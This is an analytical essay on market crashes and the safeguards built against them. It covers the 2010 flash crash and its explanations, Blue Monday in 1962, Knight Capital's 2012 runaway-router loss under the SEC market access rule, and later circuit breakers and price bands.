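David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that signs of the crash were visible in the order flow hours beforehand. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how one-sided each block is. In a block of 50,000 contracts, if buyers started the trades in 30,000 and sellers in 20,000, the imbalance is 10,000, or 0.2 of the block. A split of 45,000 to 5,000 gives 0.8. A high average over recent blocks is a danger sign, because market makers who keep buying from better-informed sellers lose money and eventually withdraw. The researchers found abnormally high readings before the crash.

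Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated VPIN in a 2014 paper and found that it reached its record high after the crash, not before. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly, and that most of its apparent success came from a mechanical link with trading volume. Part of the problem is that VPIN infers who started each trade from price changes. When the price drops sharply, the method counts most of the volume as sales, so a large price movement raises the reading almost automatically. Easley and his co-authors published a defence, but the criticism is too strong to treat VPIN as a proven warning signal.

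Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY, which normally lets a large seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York as well, had broken down before the worst of the fall. That would have left the program selling mainly to Chicago's few remaining buyers. Their account is compatible with the staffs' if arbitrage first carried the selling to New York and then failed. A similar breakdown happened in 1987, when the New York exchange's computers jammed and futures sank far below shares.

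### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. He had used a program that placed several large sell orders a little above the best offer and moved them as the price moved, so that other traders would see them but not trade with them. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the sell orders waiting in the E-mini. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

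The American authorities said that Sarao's orders contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. That is plausible, since spoofing works by making other traders lower their bids. But he had used the same method on many other days without a crash, and he stopped using it at about 2.40, roughly five minutes before the E-mini reached its low.

In 2017 Eric Aldrich, Gregory Laughlin and the former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the staffs' explanation fitted the data. Sarao's guilty plea shows that he spoofed, but it is not evidence of how far he moved the market that afternoon. At most he seems to have weakened a market that was already short of buyers.

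### Blue Monday, 1962

The market had suddenly fallen and rebounded before computers made trading decisions. On Monday 28 May 1962 the Dow fell 34.95 points, or 5.7 per cent. It kept falling on Tuesday morning, and by noon it had lost almost 8 per cent since Friday. It then regained about 84 per cent of the loss before Tuesday's close. The SEC's *The Market Break of May 1962* (1963) was part of its Special Study of Securities Markets, a broad inquiry for Congress.

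The ticker tape ran so late that people were trading on old prices. At one o'clock on Tuesday the published Dow was down 13.61 points, but based on actual trades it was up 7.72. Some orders traded at prices far from those displayed when customers sent them, and some cancellations arrived too late. At the exchange, clerks sorted some small orders in the smoking rooms.

Most of the sell orders individual investors sent on Monday had no price limit. In Standard Oil of New Jersey, stop-loss orders made up another 16 per cent of their sales. Some dealers in unlisted shares stopped making markets, and others widened their spreads, partly because the tape was late and New York prices were falling. The specialists as a group bought more than they sold that day, but the specialist in IBM often sold while the stock was falling sharply. Time's *Wall Street* (1963) quoted the words "They get frightened"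 from one specialist's testimony to the SEC.

The closest parallel to the fast traders of 2010 is the floor traders, exchange members who traded on the floor for their own accounts. The SEC had found that they usually traded with the price trend. During one drop on Monday afternoon, IBM fell nine points within a few minutes, to about 365. The floor traders sold 800 shares and bought none, while the specialist bought 700 and the public bought slightly more than it sold.

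Human dealers also prevented the kind of trade that occurred in Accenture. On Tuesday morning, sell orders for IBM so far outweighed buy orders that the stock did not start trading until about 1.45 pm. By then the market had started to rise, and 30,000 shares traded at more than four points above Monday's close.

The 1962 break resembled the flash crash, but some of the selling on Blue Monday reflected a lasting change of opinion, because shares had been falling since December 1961 and the Dow reached a new low four weeks after the rebound. The cause remained as disputed as in 2010. There were rumours that professional speculators were to blame, and SEC staff traced individual trades in eight shares because the agency thought averages and totals could mislead. Even the exchange's basic figures on its members' trading had to be revised three times in nine months.

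### Grading the parts

In the table, the level of foresight is the highest that a regulator had reached before 6 May 2010.

| Part of the crash | Closest earlier case | Novelty | Level of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: a large sale that ignored price | Portfolio insurers, 1987 | Known but faster | Describing the mechanism |
| Feedback through falling prices | Margin calls, 1929; stop-loss orders, 1962 | Known but faster | Rule in force, set too high to apply |
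| Feedback through trading volume | None known | New in kind | Apparently silent |
| Withdrawal of market makers | Dealers in unlisted shares, 1962 | Known but faster | Describing it for human dealers, asking about it for computerised firms |
| Spread from futures to shares | October 1987 | Known but faster | Describing the mechanism, in Ruder's speech of October 1987 |
| Trades at placeholder quotes | No close match | Probably new in kind | Unclear |
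| Fall and recovery within an hour | 28 and 29 May 1962 | Known but faster | Apparently silent |

The market-wide circuit breakers were meant to stop falling prices from causing more selling, but they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and its worst loss on 6 May was about 9 per cent. The futures exchange's Stop Logic was triggered by a much smaller move, but it covered only futures.

Volume feedback is the feature most likely to be new in kind. The portfolio insurers of 1987 sold more when prices fell, whereas this program sold more when other people traded more, whatever the price. The difference matters for prevention because a limit on price or on contracts sold per minute would have slowed the program, but an insurer could not accept such a limit without giving up the protection it was selling.

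It is less certain whether the problem with placeholder quotes was new. Sales had used up the waiting bids before, but a specialist on a trading floor would not have treated a one-cent placeholder as a serious bid, while a computer matched it like any other order. The exchanges already had procedures for cancelling trades at absurd prices, so isolated cases had probably happened before. Regulators knew that market makers had to show both a buying and a selling price at all times, but it is unclear whether any regulator had warned what would happen if placeholders were the only prices left.

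The existing market-wide circuit breakers were also poorly suited to such a fast recovery. They stopped trading for at least half an hour to give human buyers time to respond. On 6 May the E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause in trading. A half-hour halt starting when the pause did would have ended after most prices had returned to normal.

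## Why did Knight Capital lose 460 million dollars under a rule meant to prevent it?

On 13 January 2010, four months before the flash crash, the SEC voted to propose the market access rule, which would require automatic checks on brokers' orders. The SEC's (2010) notice explaining its reasons included a calculation of what a faulty program could do in two minutes. Two and a half years later, with the rule in force, a faulty program at Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes.

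### Trading under a broker's name

Only brokers can be members of an American stock exchange. Each member's orders carry its identifier, and the member is legally responsible for every trade made under that identifier. A hedge fund that wants to reach the exchange quickly can ask to trade under a broker's identifier. This is called direct market access if the fund's orders pass through the broker's computers, and sponsored access if they go straight to the exchange. Sponsored access without checks is the naked access that worried the Senate's witnesses in October 2009. The SEC also called it unfiltered access.

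Naked access appealed to fast traders because checks take time. People in the industry told the SEC that the rule might delay such orders by 200 to 500 microseconds. In the races on the London Stock Exchange described earlier, the winner typically won by 5 to 10 microseconds, so a firm with that delay would lose almost every race to a competitor without it.

The research firm Aite Group estimated in December 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of American share trading. When the SEC (2010) announced its proposal, Mary Schapiro compared the practice to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence.

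The extent of naked access appeared to surprise regulators, according to The Trade's *End of the naked trader*. Officials at FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reportedly believed that notices to brokers in 2002 and 2004 had in effect banned it. In the 2002 notice, the New York Stock Exchange told members to watch for duplicate orders. In the 2004 notice, the NASD told its members to consider controls against unwanted duplication. Both notices dealt with orders that customers sent electronically. The SEC described the guidance as mainly advisory, and many brokers evidently read it that way. Regulators had therefore described the danger of duplicate orders ten years before Knight's software sent out millions of them, but had left brokers considerable freedom in how they dealt with it.

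### Four trading errors

The SEC's notice listed four recent errors. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the trade, and early reports put the cost at $225 million or more. On 30 September 2008 mistaken orders from one firm drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 per cent near the end of the day. Nasdaq cancelled many of the trades and corrected the closing values of Google's shares and the Nasdaq 100 index.

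In September 2009 the broker Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million, caused by another broker that had traded through it far beyond its credit limit. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest did not respond in time, and the other broker kept trading until the close. On 4 January 2010, nine days before the SEC's vote, erroneous trades cut the share price of the technology company Rambus by about 35 per cent, and exchanges cancelled the trades.

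These errors were unusual only in their size. Nasdaq alone granted about 4,000 requests to cancel erroneous trades in 2008 and about 1,600 in 2009.

Of the four cases, only Southwest's clearly involved someone else trading through a broker. At Mizuho, the firm's own employee made the mistake. The SEC said it was particularly concerned about naked access, but it drafted the rule to cover every broker that sent orders to an exchange, including brokers trading their own money. A rule limited to naked access would not have applied to what happened at Knight.

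### 120,000 orders in two minutes

The SEC then imagined a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders for 36 million shares, worth $720 million. This is the fourth level of foresight because the SEC estimated the size of the danger.

Both the speed and the duration in this calculation are open to question. For the speed, the SEC cited a letter from Lime Brokerage (2009), which served automated traders. In it John Jacobs, Lime's director of operations, wrote that fast strategies typically generated hundreds of orders a second, and he used 100 in his own calculation. To stop an order, a sponsoring broker had to log on to a Nasdaq website, find the order and cancel it by hand. Jacobs estimated that this would take at least two minutes after the broker learned of the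 problem, and he called five minutes "more realistic".

The SEC assumed an order rate ten times Jacobs's and a duration of two minutes, which was his minimum. At the SEC's order size, 100 orders a second for two minutes come to $72 million, and 1,000 orders a second for five minutes come to $1.8 billion. Jacobs counted from when the broker knew about the fault, whereas the SEC's two minutes were the time taken to notice it. A realistic estimate would have added the two delays.

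### Programs that had already run away

Lime Brokerage had earlier told the SEC that runaway order placement was the great risk of any automated trading system, but its example was Mizuho's typing error. Two months after the SEC proposed the rule, *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gave better examples.

The best documented case took place in 2007 at Credit Suisse. A trader who was also a programmer changed the settings of an algorithm, which then went into a loop and sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. That was about 500 messages a second, half the rate in the SEC's example, but it lasted ten times as long. The exchange rejected about 400,000 of the messages, but the volume still severely slowed its traffic, and the exchange later fined the bank.

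In 2003, an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on, and the firm became insolvent in 16 seconds. The firm took 47 minutes to realise this and call its clearing bank, the bank that settled its trades, which had not noticed either. The head of the futures exchange Eurex told this story on a conference panel in 2007. The Chicago Fed did not name the firm, so the exact times are somewhat uncertain.

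At least one of the newsletter's figures cannot be right. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader entered an order for 100,000 shares in a tool that multiplied everything by 1,000, and the newsletter values the resulting order at $10.8 billion. But the 81.5 million shares that traded before the bank cancelled the order cost $875.3 million, or about $10.74 each. At that price, 100 million shares would be worth about $1.07 billion, a tenth of the stated figure.

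The Chicago Fed concluded that markets had probably not yet seen how large and fast algorithmic errors could be, and this conclusion does not depend on that number. It also quoted Robert Colby, a former senior SEC official, who had warned in September 2009 that a customer with naked access could make hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars within two minutes of the broker receiving information about its trades. So regulators and brokers knew of the danger by early 2010, though several of them used the same optimistic two-minute figure.

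### The rule and its doubters

The SEC (2010) adopted the rule unanimously on 3 November 2010, after reading 47 comment letters, by the count in WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's memorandum. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011. Two weeks before that deadline, the SEC postponed some of the requirements until 30 November 2011. The rule obliges a broker to:

- block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a limit on credit or capital set in advance;
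- block orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that look like duplicates;
- keep a written description of these controls;
- review the controls at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply.

The SEC explained in its proposal that the limits should count orders as the broker enters them, because waiting for completed trades would be too slow.

The SEC expected most of the roughly 1,295 affected brokers to need little new work. It estimated that 95 per cent could upgrade an existing system, which would take one and a half people about two weeks and cost about $39,500 in staff time, hardware and software. The other 5 per cent would have to build a system from scratch, which would take three months. Brokers that traded their own money or handled customers' orders in the traditional way might already comply in substance.

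But another law firm's memorandum, Cadwalader's *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*, predicted that the controls would be harder and more expensive to put in place than the SEC suggested. Sang Lee, founder of Aite Group, doubted that the SEC had found the right target. He told The Trade just before the vote that major blow-ups typically happened at fully regulated brokers.

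In a March 2010 article, reprinted in Themis Trading's *Read This HFT-related-Market-Structure-Abuse Commentary from Senator Kaufman* (2010), Senator Kaufman noted that naked access had grown from 9 to 38 per cent of trading in four years. He welcomed the SEC's proposal but wanted the exchanges to check every order as well, because he worried that competition might produce a race to the bottom if the checks were left entirely to brokers.

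### The eighth server

Knight was one of the ordinary brokers that the SEC expected to be close to compliance. Its general counsel, Amoruso (2010), told the SEC that the firm was the largest market maker in American shares and could make more than five million trades on a busy day. He also objected to pricing shares in fractions of a cent, partly because firms would have to rewrite their software at "considerable expense and risk". So the firm knew that changing working code was dangerous.

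The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest official account of what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order-routing program. It received a customer's order, the "parent", from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill it. Knight stopped using one SMARS function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

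Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the program once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for something else, and never retested Power Peg. From then on the program would keep trading after an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing switched it on.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders that was to start on 1 August. Knight wrote code to take part and intended it to replace Power Peg. To mark orders for the scheme, Knight's programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A server with the new code sent orders flagged "yes" to the scheme, but a server that still had the old code started Power Peg instead.

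SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the new code onto a few of them at a time, and one technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

The first sign of trouble came at about 8.01 am on 1 August, when some pre-market orders reached SMARS. An internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before trading opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had followed up the first e-mail, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the old code before the market opened.

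### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth passed them to Power Peg. Suppose a customer wanted 300 shares and Power Peg sent orders for 100 at a time. After three trades the customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded this, but the information never reached SMARS, so Power Peg kept sending orders.

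Knight's old code processed 212 customer orders in this way, leading to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. On average, each customer order led to about 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The surplus shares were going into Knight's 33 Account, which held leftover positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because flagged orders on those servers then started Power Peg too.

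By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did more than half of the trading. Knight's own trading had contributed to these moves, helping to raise the prices it paid and lower the prices it received. It lost more than $460 million on the positions, about 7 per cent of their value.

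### What would have stopped it

Knight had controls, but none that could stop the router. The SEC's findings give this picture of the firm on 1 August 2012:

| Purpose of the control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Cap the firm's total exposure | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that blocked orders |
| Catch duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it |
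| Reject bad prices | A cap 9.5 per cent from the best price, which did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction |
| Warn staff | A screen called PMON that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| Change software safely | Written procedures in other parts of the firm, but none for SMARS |
| Handle an emergency | No instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system |

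Knight's most important omission was probably the firm-wide limit. The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in about one second. Even a firm-wide limit of $300 million would have stopped the router after about two minutes. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $20 million by then.

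One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight had not applied this safeguard to SMARS, which handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed American shares.

The SEC also pointed out much simpler safeguards. A second technician might have noticed the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped.

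### How Knight concluded that it complied

Knight began assessing its controls before the July 2011 deadline. Compliance, business and technology staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or consider that PMON only displayed positions and could not block an order.

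Next they tried to write the description the rule required. A September 2011 draft left out a group that traded with the firm's own money and was a significant source of its orders. The revised draft of January 2012 left out another desk, which made markets in particular shares. Knight added that desk only in July 2012, though the desk had caused erroneous trades in the preceding months. The time staff spent correcting the description left them less time to evaluate the controls.

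In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, a weaker claim than that its controls complied. This was a drafting mistake that the chief executive did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements in support, and all of them seem to have believed that the firm was in compliance, but the procedure had mainly established that a list of controls existed.

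Knight had also had an earlier warning. Over a weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster recovery drill. On Monday morning, the market-making desk missing from the written description mistakenly kept using the test data to generate automated quotes on real exchanges. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

After the 2011 loss, the firm fixed the specific faults behind it. It limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list of steps for future rehearsals. It did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send orders by mistake. The 2012 loss was about sixty times as large, but the two failures were similar. Both times, a computer traded on leftover material (old test data in 2011, old code in 2012), and nothing between that computer and the market detected that the orders were wrong.

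### Comparing the forecast with the event

The SEC's example of 2010 and Knight's failure look alike, but their figures measure different things.

| | SEC's example | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,000 orders a second | About 1,500 trades a second |
| Average size | 300 shares | About 100 shares |
| Shares a minute | 18 million ordered | About 9 million traded |
| Duration | 2 minutes | About 45 minutes |
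| Total shares | 36 million ordered | 397 million traded |
| Dollar figure | $720 million of orders | $6.65 billion of positions |

The SEC's $720 million is the value of all orders entered, whether or not they traded. Knight's $6.65 billion is the sum of its long and short positions at the end. The value of the orders Knight entered was probably higher, because some may never have traded and some purchases and sales of the same share may have cancelled out. The ratio of the two figures therefore does not show how far off the SEC was.

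Shares per minute are easier to compare, although Knight's figure counts trades and the SEC's counts orders. Knight traded at about half the rate at which the SEC's hypothetical program placed orders, which is very close for a round-number illustration published two and a half years earlier. But Knight's trading lasted more than 22 times as long. Over 45 minutes, the SEC's program would have ordered 810 million shares, worth $16.2 billion.

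The SEC had therefore described the danger well, estimated its speed and put a rule in force against it, which is the fifth level of foresight. The harm was larger than before but of a known kind, since the algorithm at Credit Suisse had also repeated itself because it received no instruction to stop. Old code on a forgotten server was an unusual trigger, but a program that sends too many orders does the same damage whatever triggers it.

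### Where the SEC went wrong

The SEC was too optimistic about how quickly people would stop a faulty program, and it already had evidence against its two-minute figure. Southwest's customer had traded for the rest of the day despite alerts, according to the SEC's notice. Credit Suisse's loop had lasted 20 minutes, and Jacobs had called two minutes a minimum. At Knight, senior staff saw the positions at the opening, but they had no way to find the source and no instructions to disconnect the system while they looked.

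Still, this mistake probably made little difference to the rule. The SEC offered two minutes as an example rather than the worst case, and its remedy was an automatic block, which works however slowly people react. A more realistic figure might have persuaded firms to prepare for emergencies, which the rule's list of specific controls did not mention. When the SEC charged Knight with having no procedures for emergencies or for installing new code, it had to rely on the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access. A firm that followed only the list could have overlooked both kinds of procedures.

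The more serious misjudgement was about compliance. The SEC thought that ordinary brokers already nearly complied with the rule, and Knight's staff believed the same about their own firm. The rule left each firm to review its own controls and certify the result, which is a weak test when the reviewers share the assumption being tested. Sang Lee had been right about where to look, since Knight was a fully regulated broker. This was not naked access, because the orders that started the trouble came from other brokers and passed through Knight's own checks.

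Kaufman's checks at the exchanges might have helped, because they would not have relied on Knight to assess itself. Their effect would have been limited, since SMARS spread its orders over several trading venues and no single exchange could see the firm's whole position. But an exchange could have spotted Knight sending thousands of near-identical orders in one stock.

Competition for speed gave brokers a reason to weaken their checks, and two months after Knight's loss the Chicago Fed (2012) warned that some might do so. The SEC's findings don't suggest that Knight left out its checks for that reason. Knight seems never to have asked whether SMARS needed them.

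Firms also had no example of what the SEC would punish. Its case against Knight, announced on 16 October 2013, was the first under the rule (SEC 2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. By then it had lost nearly forty times that amount and merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

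## Did the safeguards adopted afterwards work?

The reforms that followed the flash crash nearly eliminated trades at absurd prices in large companies' shares. They did less to prevent faulty orders and breakdowns at exchanges, and most of them did not apply to government bonds or currencies. One morning in 2015, one of the safeguards caused some of the market's problems.

| Safeguard | In force from | What it does |
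|---|---|---|
| Ban on placeholder quotes | December 2010 | Keeps market makers' quotes in large companies' shares within about 8 per cent of the best price |
| Price bands for single shares | April 2013 | Block trades too far from the recent average price |
| New market-wide circuit breakers | April 2013 | Halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent |
| Regulation SCI | November 2015 | Makes exchanges and clearinghouses test their computers, keep backups and report failures |
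| Europe's algorithmic trading rules | January 2018 | Make firms test their programs and be able to cancel all their orders at once |
| Consolidated audit trail | June 2020 for brokers | Records share and option orders from start to finish |
| CFTC's automated trading proposal | Never | Would have made futures firms control and test their programs |

### Trades at a cent

Regulators first tried a simple halt. From June 2010, trading in a large company's share stopped for five minutes if the price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. The halt came only after the bad trade, and one mistaken trade could trigger it.

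Price bands replaced it in 2013. Each share's band is set around its average price over the last five minutes, normally 5 per cent either way for large companies. For the invented $20 share, the band would run from $19 to $21. The mistyped order to sell 25,000 shares would stop after 3,000, as it would have under the limit at BATS, but the band applies on every exchange. If the best offer stays at $19 for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

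The band moves with the average, so it does not stop a slow slide. If a share falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average is about 2.5 per cent above the current price, so the price stays inside the band. A steady fall has to reach roughly 2 per cent a minute to cause a halt.

The exchanges reported that they cancelled fewer trades after the price bands took effect, and that the bands prevented trades at prices outside them. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent, also cites the agency's own economists, who found less short-lived volatility than under the earlier halts, though the result depended on the method.

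In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands, possibly caused by new software, left some shares without proper limits. Trades far from the market price, which the bands were meant to prevent, happened again. Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, which had been trading above $600,000, sold for $185.10 before the New York Stock Exchange halted them and cancelled the trades.

Researchers disagree about whether halts in single shares calm trading afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found in Nasdaq order books that halts helped traders work out a price but were followed by extra volatility and thinner liquidity. Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found lower volatility and narrower spreads after halts in Tokyo. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so a 30-yen limit, for example, is 3 per cent of a 1,000-yen share but 3.75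 per cent of an 800-yen share. This lets researchers compare shares that came close to a halt for reasons unrelated to the news about them. The results may differ because the two markets halt and reopen shares differently.

### Setting the market-wide threshold

The first circuit breakers, adopted in October 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points and again at 400 points, which were then falls of 12 and 19 per cent. The thresholds did not change as share prices rose, so by July 1996 they were equal to falls of only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The SEC and CFTC urged the exchanges to raise them, and in early 1997 the exchanges moved to 350 and 550 points.

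On 27 October 1997, amid financial trouble in Asia, the Dow reached the first threshold at 2.36 pm, down 4.54 per cent. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped until 3.06, and by 3.30 the Dow had hit the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The Dow rose 4.7 per cent the next day. SEC staff concluded in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) that the first halt had been harmless but of little use and the early closure unnecessary.

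In April 1998 the exchanges changed the thresholds for halting trading to falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The fall in the flash crash was just short of the first threshold, but reaching it would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow a 10 per cent halt after 2.30 pm. The present thresholds are lower and use the S&P 500 index. The first two halts last 15 minutes and can occur until 3.25 pm, and the third closes the market for the day.

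The new version operated for the first time in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The table shows falls from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of the 7 per cent halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am, one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

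The exchanges and FINRA examined these halts with advisers from six financial firms. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) found that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time each day and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The futures exchange had to stop trading by hand after a telephone call, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the minute or so this took. The group judged that the halts had calmed the market. Volatility fell after trading resumed, but it might have fallen anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

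In April 2025 the S&P 500 fell 4.8 per cent and then 6 per cent on consecutive days after President Trump announced new tariffs. Neither fall triggered a market-wide halt. The percentages that applied in October 1997 would have stopped trading on both days, which is a point in favour of the current thresholds. On the next trading day, 7 April, the index rose sharply within minutes on a false report that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The market-wide halts could not have interrupted the rise because they apply only to falls.

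### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory of the magnet effect, in which traders' fear of a trading halt can help cause one. Suppose a fund plans to sell $60 million of shares, $10 million an hour for six hours. After the first sale, the market falls almost to the level at which trading would stop for the day. The fund may sell the other $50 million at once for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough funds do this, their selling pushes the market down to that level and triggers the halt.

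The October 1997 closure fits this theory. SEC staff calculated that S&P 500 shares fell 0.01 per cent a minute in the morning, 0.03 per cent in the period before the first halt, and 0.10 per cent between the two halts. Almost all the firms the staff interviewed thought the second threshold had pulled the market down. But the fall did not accelerate steadily as the threshold approached, and firms that traded by quantitative models said they had not changed their selling. The staff concluded that one event could not settle the question.

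China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit 5 per cent at 1.12 pm and 7 per cent at 1.33 pm, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the two levels at 9.42 and 9.58 am, so the market was open for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman said the breaker was "not the main reason" for the slump but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one.

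Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied Chinese index futures second by second during the four days the circuit breaker was in force and the ten trading days before. As the index neared a threshold that would trigger the breaker, sudden price jumps became more likely, and demand to trade rose while the supply of waiting orders did not. Nearing the same levels had no such effect in the earlier period, when there was no breaker.

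Other changes weaken that comparison. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, noted that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to end, which gave other investors a reason to sell first. It also reported that the breaker would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer. China had chosen a first threshold that its market often crossed, and had set the second only two percentage points higher.

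*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an approaching trading halt can push prices down. Investors who cannot trade during a halt have to carry the risk of bad news, so shares are worth less to them as a halt approaches. The price must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. In E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020, the researchers found the predicted rise in volatility and trading as a halt approached. But falling markets tend to be more volatile even when no halt is near, so the size of the effect is difficult to isolate.

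Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as a halt approached. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reported that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) found that trading volume fell near the limit in most cases.

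The MWCB Working Group's argument against a magnet effect is weak. It pointed out that on each of the four days the index kept falling past 7 per cent and stopped short of 13. That shows the index did not settle at 7 per cent, but it does not show whether people sold faster as the index approached that level.

The clearest cases of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, are October 1997 and January 2016. Both times, the market had a second threshold, not far beyond the first, that would end trading for the day. A seller caught by a 15-minute halt loses little by waiting and so has much less reason to rush. On this reading, the magnet effect is real but depends on how the halts are designed. No American market has come near the present 20 per cent threshold, so nobody knows how traders would behave there.

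### The funds that could not be priced

On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, American share prices dropped sharply at the opening. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) reports that price bands halted trading in 302 of the 1,569 exchange-traded funds. Including similar products, there were more than 1,000 halts in 327 securities, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*. One estimate put these at about 85 per cent of the day's halts.

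Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the stocks it owns. If a fund share trades at $80 but represents $100 of stocks, a market maker can buy the fund share, sell the stocks and keep the $20. But if some of those stocks have not opened or are halted, the market maker cannot sell them or be sure that the holdings are worth $100. Market makers then bid low or stop bidding, and the fund's price falls until it reaches its own price band and trading in the fund halts too. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that market makers need orderly trading in a fund's holdings to value the fund, according to Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016).

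The halts did not start the trouble. An SEC staff note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that just after the opening, exchange-traded products had over 90 per cent fewer orders than usual waiting near the best price, while trading was several times heavier. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to halt as those with the smallest. But the bands made recovery harder. Reopening auctions often produced prices that led straight to another halt, and other venues could resume trading before the main exchange had found a price. The bands also narrowed from 10 to 5 per cent at 9.45, just as many prices were rebounding. The exchanges changed the reopening process in November 2017 and removed the wider opening bands in February 2020.

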